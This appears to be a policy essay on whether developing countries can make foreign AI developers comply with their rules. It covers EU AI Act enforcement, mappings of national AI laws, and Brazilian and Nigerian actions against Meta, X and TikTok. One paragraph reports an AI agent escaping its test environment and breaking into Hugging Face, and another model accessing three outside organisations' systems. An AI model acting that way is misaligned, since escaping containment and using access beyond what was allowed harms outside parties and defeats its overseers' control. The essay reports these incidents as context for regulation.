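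The model treats C as a yearly cost, which makes some rules look harder to impose than they are. If the $300 million change is a one-off and the ten markets keep their rule for five years, the profit at stake is $2 billion, and the chance of detection needed for compliance falls from 75% to 15%, assuming that a developer caught early loses all five years' profit. The model also leaves out precedent and competition. A developer might refuse a cheap rule because it expects fifty other governments to copy it, or accept an unprofitable one to keep a competitor out.

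### The EU AI Act as the strongest test

The EU has 450 million fairly rich consumers and a long record of regulating foreign companies. If market access can't influence frontier developers there, it is unlikely to do so in a poorer market. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the Greek copyright agency OPI explains.

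The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. The Act uses training with at least 10²⁵ computing operations as a proxy for this risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also document the results and report serious incidents to the AI Office, with shorter deadlines for worse incidents. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the three duties are most useful together, because incident reports show where the tests and documents fell short.

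A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer is on the list, and neither is Meta, which said that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that non-signatories have the same legal obligations under the Act and must show in some other way that they meet them.

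In 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive settings such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 for most and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The same package added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had predicted from the Commission's original proposal.

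Enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order changes, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

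The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

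The first difficult case arose from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

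Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think it doesn't, because the Act exempts research. If they are right, a larger market wouldn't remove this limit, because power over sales begins only when a company offers a product, and some of the most serious accidents may happen before then.

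After nearly four months, enforcement had consisted only of questions. Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers, members of the European Parliament and campaign groups ask the EU to go further, with measures up to fines and removal from the market. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Staffing also limits enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

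In the model's terms, the EU has a very large F and a modest p. A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum fine of $900 million. Even with a 5% chance of detection, it should accept any duty that costs less than $45 million a year. Reports and tests cost far less than that, which may be why most leading American developers signed the Code a year before anyone could fine them. Nobody has yet seen how a developer responds to an order that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars.

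### Does compliance in Europe help anyone else?

A Kenyan or Guatemalan user benefits from the EU's rules only if developers apply them outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues summarise two writers who disagree on whether developers will. Joel Christoph's April 2026 article, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, argues that companies can limit AI compliance to Europe in a way they could not with privacy compliance. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems in which they stored and processed data, and running a weaker parallel system for other countries then made no economic sense. An AI developer can offer the same model everywhere but give full risk assessments to European customers and the minimum to everyone else. The second tier costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists.

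M. V. Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, an AI-safety research programme in Kenya, argues instead that a company that has signed the Code of Practice will follow it worldwide. Iradukunda reasons that the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually mean changing the model, though he thinks EU rules can influence this only if they are specific early enough. Iradukunda's argument is about those same models. Their main disagreement is over how much of the Code requires changes to a model and how much requires documents about it.

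Whether a duty imposed in one country protects users elsewhere depends mostly on what it requires a company to do. If a developer protects a model's parameters against theft, or trains the model to refuse to help with nerve agents, users everywhere benefit because there is only one model. Filters, labels and age checks are added on top of the model, and a developer can turn them on country by country. Documents are even easier to confine to one country, except for training summaries, which anyone can read once a company publishes them. A country with no AI law therefore benefits from safeguards on the model itself, but cannot count on getting the added features or the documents.

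Christoph's February article suggests how a small market might get developers' safety reports. If the AI Office required every report to state in a standard form which version was tested, by whom and how, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the report without repeating the work. A regulator in Nairobi could do the same. Sending an existing report to one more government costs the developer almost nothing (C is close to zero), and the government knows at once if the report doesn't arrive (p is close to 100%), so even a very small market can expect compliance. The time to set this up is limited, though. Schwab and colleagues relay Christoph's later warning that when official guidance is missing, companies build separate compliance packages for each jurisdiction, which are costly to unify afterwards.

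If a country's own law secured a copied report, the country would gain only the information in that report. The law would not make the model any safer than the EU's rules or the developer's own plans had already made it.

### Leicht's case that foreign law no longer works

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in early 2026, Anton Leicht writes that the "heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over". He tells AI safety campaigners, mostly in rich countries, to stop trying to influence American developers through foreign law. If he is right about Europe, his conclusion applies even more strongly to countries with smaller markets.

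Leicht treats rules on market entry as rules on development. A developer can't build a wholly separate product for each important market, so a condition on selling a model there is in effect a condition on how the company makes it. This reasoning applies to only some duties. A company can provide a training summary or an incident report without changing how it develops its models, so Leicht's conclusions about development rules do not automatically apply to these requirements.

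Leicht's next premise is that the AI Act, the leading attempt to constrain foreign developers, is already failing. It is unpopular, the EU has delayed it several times, and it reflects what legislators believed about AI in 2023. But the 2026 delay did not apply to the rules on frontier models, and the AI Office began using its powers over those models within weeks of receiving them. Leicht already concedes part of this, saying that the Act's weaknesses apply least to its provisions on general-purpose AI and calling the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool.

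Leicht's main reservation is political. He argues that whenever a duty becomes a real burden, an American developer can get help from its government, and Europe will back down. There is some evidence for this. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, and that Europe then postponed the most consequential parts of its AI law. It also says that public sources can't show how much the pressure contributed to the postponement compared with practical problems in applying the law.

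However, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a separate competition law in July 2026. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The AI Office still sent its first requests for information a few weeks later. This is only weak evidence against Leicht, because he predicts retreat when a rule becomes burdensome, and answering these requests isn't much of a burden.

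He also thinks the conditions that made the GDPR possible no longer exist. Rules that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies work best the first time, when mid-level officials can negotiate them quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians notice. AI now gets attention from heads of government, and the US government watches who regulates American companies.

But public attention doesn't always favour the developers. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and Brussels has renewed its push for a global agreement as a result. Leicht expects that even a Democratic administration wouldn't welcome European regulation of American AI. He may be right, but an administration under pressure from its own voters to control AI companies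 has less reason to punish another country for a similar rule. Small countries may also be able to legislate quietly. A labelling rule in Barbados is unlikely to attract the White House's attention, so it would have the low profile that Leicht says such laws need, but Barbados lacks the market they also need.

Leicht's last premise is that the gain isn't worth the effort. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, already makes large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and he doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much. But the two laws differ in what they cover. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. The EU's AI Office can also test a model itself and restrict its sale.

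Leicht's argument about priorities is stronger. He says a middle power that uses its scarce leverage against the United States to make frontier models safer bears the whole political burden, while the entire world benefits. Nigeria would have better uses for the same leverage, such as getting cheaper access or protecting its own users.

The comply, evade or leave model supports part of Leicht's conclusion without relying on his political argument. Even if Washington does nothing, a single developing country cannot expect to impose a costly change on a frontier model. This is no reason to abandon low-cost rules on how companies treat local users. Leicht also wants middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI and on defences against its misuse.

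### Guatemala and the adoption of other people's rules

A country that writes no AI rules of its own may still adopt foreign ones. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how this could happen without any demand from the EU. A Guatemalan software company that wants European customers has to meet EU standards, which means spending on lawyers, technology and staff. Because its competitors at home don't have these costs, it will most likely lobby the Guatemalan government to impose the EU's standards on everyone. If it succeeds, Guatemala will have adopted rules it had no part in writing.

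This forecast depends on Guatemala having enough AI exporters to form a lobby, but the incentives are plausible, and they favour companies that already sell in Europe. Suppose an EU-style compliance file costs $200,000 (an invented figure). The exporter has already paid for one, and so has any foreign developer that sells in Europe. A local start-up with $500,000 in annual revenue and customers only in Guatemala would have to spend 40% of that revenue on one. A law meant to control powerful foreign companies would then cost them almost nothing, and it would widen the technology gap by weakening their local competitors.

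The borrowed rules may also suit the country badly. Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that developing countries differ from the EU in social norms, economic conditions and capacity to enforce rules. Timing is another problem, since a country that had copied the AI Act's original calendar would have begun applying the high-risk rules in August 2026, sixteen months before the EU.

Fewer governments have copied the EU's AI Act than its supporters hoped. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, calls Peru the exception. Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's and seventeen bills, though analysts doubt that it has the oversight to make them work. CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. That count may be low, since Schwab and colleagues describe bills in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, though none of these is law yet. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares the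 Brussels effect with a looser theory, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other's results. Under that theory, Guatemala could adopt only the parts of the Act that suit it.

Guatemala could also use the EU's power without copying its law. Schwab and colleagues report Iradukunda's proposal that a country keep its own record of serious AI incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office. The Office can make a frontier developer fix or withdraw a model, which Guatemala can't, and evidence from Guatemala might persuade it to do so. The Office would still decide which cases to pursue, and Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements.

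## Which AI rules developing countries have, and who can enforce them

To have an effect, a rule must be legally binding and apply to someone who can do what it requires, and an authority must be able to catch and punish breaches. Without all three, Guatemala could copy a European law word for word and not change what any company does. Kenya's national AI strategy promises a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it binds no company. India's February 2026 rules on online content are binding, but they apply to the platforms that carry AI-generated material, not to the developers whose models produce it.

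### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The most detailed count of such rules is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories. In June and July 2026, five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, using AI tools to help extract the relevant passages. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The mapping includes only documents aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and it records every provision on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, or the reporting of serious incidents. It also records where a full search found nothing.

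The search produced 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 (22%) are in binding law, and 44 of those are from the EU and Brazil. Another 126 are recommendations from bodies that cannot enforce them.

Rules on testing AI have the least legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as applying to developers. Either way, no developing country in the study has such a requirement in force. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow the organisation that builds or uses the AI to test it itself.

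The mapping has limits that matter for poorer countries. It covers what documents require but not whether anyone obeys them. It leaves out defence, and general AI and privacy laws that don't address general-purpose models. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their variety, so the percentages don't describe the whole world. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete.

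### Seven developing countries: laws in force and bills

The table is current to the end of July 2026, with later updates for Brazil and Kenya. It includes one Peruvian decree that falls outside the mapping because it covers AI in general.

| Country | Binding rules in force | Whom they mainly reach | General AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Three, under judicial, electoral and criminal law | Courts, distributors of campaign material, offenders | In the Chamber of Deputies |
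| Chile | None found | – | Before Congress since 2024 |
| India | One, on online intermediaries | Platforms | None found |
| Kenya | None found | – | Senate committee advises against it |
| Nigeria | None found | – | Pending |
| Peru | A criminal statute and a decree on AI in general | Offenders, organisations that use AI | Already has a general AI law |
| South Africa | None found | – | None; the government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026 |

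Brazil has the most binding law of the seven. Its National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours and can order corrections. This is one of only three provisions in the mapping that set both a deadline for reporting and a consequence for missing it, and the other two are European. A 2026 resolution by Brazil's electoral court applies to people who distribute AI-generated campaign material, but neither rule applies to the model's developer.

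Brazil's general AI bill would apply to AI developers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. The president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed a vote in June 2026 because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still in the Chamber in November. It would make developers pay copyright holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), so it aims to share the benefits of AI as well as make it safe. A committee has also approved a separate consumer rights bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*).

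Kenya came close to passing a broad AI law but now seems to be retreating. Its 2026 bill drew partly on the EU's AI Act and sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with the heaviest duties in areas such as finance and health (Capital FM Kenya, *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems*, 2026). A Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). The committee wants a national policy first (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). Cai and Guan had placed Kenya among the states wary of costly compliance rules, and the committee's reasons support that.

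Chile's bill has little support. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in its present form. One said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed the government's redraft, which stayed close to the European model. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't backed the bill.

Okolo and Raji describe four AI bills that Nigeria's House of Representatives combined and passed at second reading in December 2024. One of them lists ethical principles and penalties but does not define risk levels and includes few technical requirements. A broader digital-economy bill from 2025 goes further and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

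Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding AI bills, while countries with larger AI industries have mostly chosen voluntary approaches. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to propose more ambitious rules. A simpler explanation is that a demanding bill is easy to draft and meets opposition when a legislature has to vote on it. Chile and Kenya fit that explanation so far.

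### More coverage, but little of it binding

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers far more countries and a wider range of rules than the first study. It assessed 135 countries, 98 of them in the Global South, for government policies on 17 topics, such as children's rights, labour protection and public purchasing of AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Between the index's two editions, the average number of topics a country covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 (83%) in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 (35%) in the Global North. The South's percentage increase was larger because it started from a much lower number, but the North added more topics, and its lead grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

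The difference in legal force is larger. When countries in the Global South cover a topic, they have no binding rules on it in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the Global North. The index also records 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, only nine of them in the Global South.

That last comparison exaggerates the difference, because the index counts the same EU law separately for each member state and topic. The AI Act and related EU laws account for 51 of the 76 gains. Without those, the Global South has nine of the remaining 25 gains, which is still only 36%, although it makes up almost three-quarters of the countries in the index.

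The two studies disagree most about Peru. Adams and colleagues credit it with the widest binding coverage in the Global South, mainly because a 2025 decree addresses 13 of the 17 topics. The decree bans manipulative AI and requires human-rights assessments before organisations use high-risk systems in hiring, education or essential services. Schwab and colleagues credit Peru only with prohibitions, because they exclude rules on AI in general. Both findings can be right, because Peru has a broad law on how people use AI but almost nothing specific to general-purpose models. Doubts about Peru's capacity for oversight make it unclear whether the decree protects anyone in practice.

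Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation that funds work on AI, argues in a foreword to the index that southern countries lack bargaining power, not legal skill. In his view, they hesitate to impose rules on the companies that supply their technology because they can't yet replace it. This plausibly explains the lack of rules on developers, but it explains less about rules on local use. Ethiopia depends on foreign AI too, yet its 2024 privacy law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people demand that a human intervene. The Kenyan committee was worried about local companies.

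Even a binding rule needs someone to apply it. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55% of active policies worldwide and 45% of those in the Global South. Much of this implementation was modest, such as the training courses or workshops that 70 countries had run. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body.

### The argument for regulating use

A country without a frontier developer may still be able to govern AI well if it concentrates on the people and companies that use it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, make the fullest case for this. They reason as follows:

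1. Building a leading model takes extraordinary resources, but adapting one to a particular job is much like ordinary software work. Small and medium-sized companies can do it, so a country should have many local deployers.
2. Those companies operate inside the country, so its authorities can punish them without help from abroad.
3. With many deployers in competition, none has the power of a large platform. Companies that obey the rules also want their competitors to obey, so they have a reason to help with enforcement, for example by suing.
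4. Regulators therefore face less of a disadvantage in information and staff than they do against a giant foreign company.

The comply, evade or leave model supports the second step. A Kenyan bank that uses a foreign model to assess loan applications, for example, can't leave Kenya to avoid a rule, because its whole business is there. Bank inspectors also already know it well. If the central bank requires a person to review every rejected application, the model's developer doesn't have to agree or even know about it, and the developer's home state has little reason to retaliate over a rule on Kenyan banks. But the bank pays for the reviewers, and the rule, though it protects borrowers, doesn't constrain the companies that are ahead in AI.

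The first and third steps depend on how people get access to AI. Hacker and colleagues wrote mainly about companies that adapt a model and sell the result, and their argument depends on competition among those companies. But many people in developing countries use a chatbot run directly by its developer. In that case there is no local company in between, and the government, with all the disadvantages of a small market, has to regulate a foreign supplier.

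A model's dangerous capabilities are even harder to control through rules on use, because the developer determines them during training. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety measures determines whether a model can produce these images. If it can, people can generate them wherever the model is available. A country can prosecute someone who makes such an image, but only after the harm is done. It can seldom prosecute users who are abroad, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a Kenyan hospital's computers from another country.

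Most existing prohibitions have this weakness. Of the 127 in the mapping, 90 ban a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hacker and colleagues accept that rules on deployers cannot deal with every risk and propose that deployer states work together on international technical standards to influence developers.

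### Using the regulators a country already has

A government doesn't necessarily need a new authority to regulate AI use. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments created only 31 of them for that purpose. About 48% of the 144 have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 AI bodies do. These four are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and an AI commissioner that Kenya's stalled bill would create. By subtraction, about 65 of the 113 older bodies, or 58%, have enforcement powers.

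Eleven jurisdictions, including India, have set up an institute or office to evaluate AI, but only the EU's has the legal power to act on what it finds. This count covers formal powers, not technical expertise, so an older regulator that can fine a company may still have no staff who understand the company's software.

A central bank can make even non-binding guidance effective because it already licenses banks, receives their reports and can raise problems at inspections. The Central Bank of the UAE's 2026 guidance on AI is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The guidance also calls for qualified external reviewers to assess the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. A foreign developer that wants Emirati banks as customers may therefore have to cooperate with a review that the central bank couldn't easily impose on it directly.

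The UAE is rich, but most poorer countries also license their banks. They need a supervisor willing to give those banks instructions. The mapping's five financial documents, from India, Israel, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom, contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable guidance. None of the 15 is from India, because India's document is an advisory committee's report and doesn't instruct banks to do anything.

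According to one expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, Chile's consumer agency influenced companies without a new law. It recommended that they be open about their use of AI, and industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The change may have other causes. For example, some companies may have bought software that already carried the notice for customers elsewhere. Still, small countries could copy the recommendation, because it was cheap to follow and easy to check.

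Older regulators' reporting rules can also miss harm caused by AI. Companies may have to report data breaches, service failures and suspicious payments, but a model that rejects creditworthy borrowers might cause none of these, so nobody would have to report it. Governments can sometimes fix this with a small change to existing rules. For example, India's computer emergency response team listed AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations should report under an existing six-hour deadline.

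Developers are harder to reach through regulation. The mapping has 97 provisions in rules for particular sectors, such as finance, health or elections. Only four of them concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and no authority can enforce any of those four.

### Do rules from rich countries suit poorer ones?

The Kenyan senators' worry about local innovation is part of a broader objection to importing rules. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, of which two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. LaForge argues that rich countries worry mainly about misuse, such as weapons or disinformation, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", or missing out on AI's potential benefits for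 farming, health and education. He says that licences for models, or monitoring bodies with heavy reporting requirements, might suit Brussels, but in Nairobi or Brasília they could stifle start-ups, slow the adoption of useful tools and create risks to human rights.

Regulation can itself put human rights at risk, since a government can abuse the powers it takes to monitor AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments they assessed, including those of Brazil, Chile, India and Kenya, had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public places. The 35 also include rich democracies, and secretive states may be missing because nobody could document their use of AI.

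LaForge wants poorer countries' own concerns to have equal weight with misuse, which is an argument for different rules rather than no rules. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is one attempt to give those concerns more weight. It has a separate risk category for environmental damage, including electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, a choice Okolo and Raji connect with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. Another category covers threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. The strategy isn't binding, but a parliament could write binding rules to address the same risks.

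The objection applies least to rules on a government's own use of AI. A binding Colombian directive from 2025 requires public bodies to publish what each of their algorithmic systems is for, what data it uses and who developed it. Such a rule puts little burden on start-ups, doesn't depend on a foreign developer's consent, and limits the state power that worries LaForge. But only 18% of the countries in the index require governments to disclose the AI systems they use.

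## What happened when developing countries enforced rules against technology companies

Several developing countries have enforced rules against the companies behind Facebook, X, TikTok and the iPhone, and two of these disputes concerned AI directly. No developing country has yet forced a foreign company to redesign a frontier model, but eight cases from six countries show how companies respond when a poorer country tries to make them obey. The governments used three main tools: orders to do or stop doing something, fines, and blocks or sales bans that cut the company off from its customers.

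### Brazil and Meta's AI training data

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on users' public posts. On 2 July the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. Meta would be fined R$50,000, or about $9,000, for each day it failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

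Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* follows the dispute through three decisions. Meta had relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in Brazilian privacy law that lets a company use personal data without permission if people could reasonably expect that use. The ANPD doubted that this ground applied, because posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, which the law protects more strictly. It also doubted that people who had shared photographs with friends years earlier could have expected them to be used to train an AI model.

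The ANPD also compared Meta's treatment of Brazilians with its treatment of Europeans. Meta told EU users about the new policy through emails and in-app notifications, while Brazilians had to find it on Meta's privacy pages. Brazilians who wanted to refuse had to go through eight steps to reach the form.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or evidence, but it gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped the training. Meta then submitted a plan with a timetable, and on 30 August the ANPD let the training resume. Under the plan, Meta would notify users at least 30 days before using their data, make the opt-out form easier to reach, open it to people without accounts, and leave out the data of anyone under 18. The notifications began on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Following data protection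 authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024).

The fine was too small to explain why Meta gave way. Meta had 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil, and even if it had owed the fine for all 59 days between the order and the agreement, the total would have been under R$3 million, or roughly $530,000. Meta had more to fear from what the ANPD might do next. It also had little reason to resist, since it had already designed similar notices for Europe.

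Of the eight cases, this is the clearest example of regulation offsetting the gap. Meta was giving Europeans better notice than Brazilians until a Brazilian authority objected, so without the order, Brazilians probably would not have received the same treatment that September. But the gain was small, because Meta can still train on adults' posts unless they object. The ANPD left open whether "legitimate interests" can justify that training. The decision also didn't settle whether Meta had used Brazilian posts before the order, or what should happen to them if it had.

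### Brazil's block of X

On the day the ANPD lifted its order against Meta, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide block of Elon Musk's social network, X. The company had ignored court orders to remove content and block certain users, and it had no legal representative in Brazil, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024). When a company has no representative, nobody in the country can receive court orders on its behalf or answer for disobeying them.

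Musk at first vowed not to comply, according to DW's *Brazil allows Musk's X to resume services in country* (2024). X then briefly got around the block by using cybersecurity services that changed its internet address, so Moraes fined the company 5 million reais, Latin Times reports. The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover what X owed.

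By late September, X had blocked nine accounts under investigation and appointed a representative. The court still required X to pay its fines before resuming service, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024), which says X had more than 21.5 million users in the country. X paid R$28.6 million ($5.1 million), after first sending the money to the wrong bank account, and Moraes lifted the block on 8 October.

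The fines on X came to about 24 cents per Brazilian user, so the 39-day block probably did more to change Musk's mind. During a block, advertisers can't reach users, who may switch to a rival network and not come back. Starlink mattered because it gave the court another Musk asset to seize.

X's concessions applied only in Brazil. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) notes that X didn't say whether it might later reinstate some of the accounts. The representative may matter more in the long run, since the court will have someone to send its next order to. Brazilians disagreed about whether the court should have silenced those accounts at all, and its success doesn't settle that.

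### Brazil's move towards larger fines and AI tools

The ANPD has since become much more forceful. In August 2026 it fined ByteDance, TikTok's owner, R$153.7 million (about $30 million) for mishandling the data of children and teenagers. The daily penalty of R$50,000 that it threatened Meta with in 2024 would have taken more than eight years to reach that sum. ANPD (2026) announced that ByteDance also committed to a compliance plan. The fine far exceeds everything the authority had collected before, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data protection watchdog fines TikTok* (2026).

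TikTok must also delete data it gathered improperly and restrict minors' access, according to Sales's *Entenda a decisão da ANPD que multou o TikTok* (2026). O Dia's *Agência multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 milhões por falha na proteção* (2026) reported that the company had ten working days to appeal, so the amount Brazil collects may differ from the announced fine.

The same month, the authority suspended live streams on Discord, a chat service (Panho, 2026, *Anabolizada no governo Lula, agência abre nova era de controle das redes*). Because users lose only one feature, the government risks less public anger than it would by blocking the whole service, and it can keep up the pressure for longer.

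Next, the ANPD plans to check whether other platforms and AI tools, including ChatGPT, comply with Brazil's main internet law (Panho, 2026, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*). ANPD's *Nota Informativa 4* sets out a separate plan to monitor apps that create or alter intimate images of other people. The authority will also write to the app stores that carry these apps, because a 2026 decree gives stores duties to combat criminal content. Going through the stores is sensible because the maker of such an app may have no staff or money in Brazil, while Apple and Google have plenty of both. Neither plan has yet produced a known result against an AI developer.

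### Nigeria's fines and Meta's threat to leave

By the spring of 2025, three Nigerian regulators had imposed penalties on Meta totalling $290.3 million, by BusinessDay's count. The consumer protection agency (FCCPC) imposed $220 million, the advertising regulator ₦60 billion ($37.5 million), and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission $32.8 million.

The Data Protection Commission imposed the smallest fine but made the most ambitious demands. It issued its orders in February 2025, after a 17-month investigation involving the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. Meta had to get people's express consent before using their behaviour to choose advertisements, get the commission's approval before sending their data abroad, and stop collecting data about people who didn't use its services. It also had to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy, and link to videos about the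 dangers of unfair data use.

Meta sued, and warned in its court filings that it might have to "effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. Techpoint Africa reports that Meta called the demands an unreasonable burden, and that WhatsApp had threatened to leave in 2024 after the $220 million fine. The government called the new warning blackmail. It said Texas, India, South Korea, France and Australia had all sanctioned Meta for similar breaches without receiving such a threat, according to TRT Afrika's *Meta threatens to shut down Facebook, Instagram in Nigeria amid fine dispute* (2025).

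Reports such as Semafor's *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps* (2025) linked the threat to the $220 million fine, which a tribunal had just upheld. But Meta would pay the fine only once, whereas the orders would have cost it money for as long as it stayed in Nigeria. Suppose Meta earned $3 a year from each of 60 million Nigerians, half of them refused consent, and untargeted advertisements earned half as much per person. Meta would lose $45 million a year, more than the data protection commission's separate fine. On those invented figures, it would still earn $135 million a year by staying, so leaving would make little sense unless it expected other governments to copy the orders.

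Meta stayed, and in a settlement dated 30 October 2025 the commission wrote off the $32.8 million fine, set aside its orders and promised not to bring new proceedings over the same matters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid the commission's lawyers and agreed to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection measures. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained the agreement, and its findings appear in allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The agreement shows that Meta didn't pay the fine, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, had described the deal as a settlement "for $32.8 million".

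| Subject | The commission's orders, February 2025 | The settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | Express consent every time | An "appropriate lawful basis" |
| Sending data abroad | Only with the commission's approval | "Safeguards" |
| Data about non-users | Stop collecting it | No specific term |
| Equal opportunities with European and American users | Required | No term |
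| Payment | $32.8 million | The commission's legal fees |

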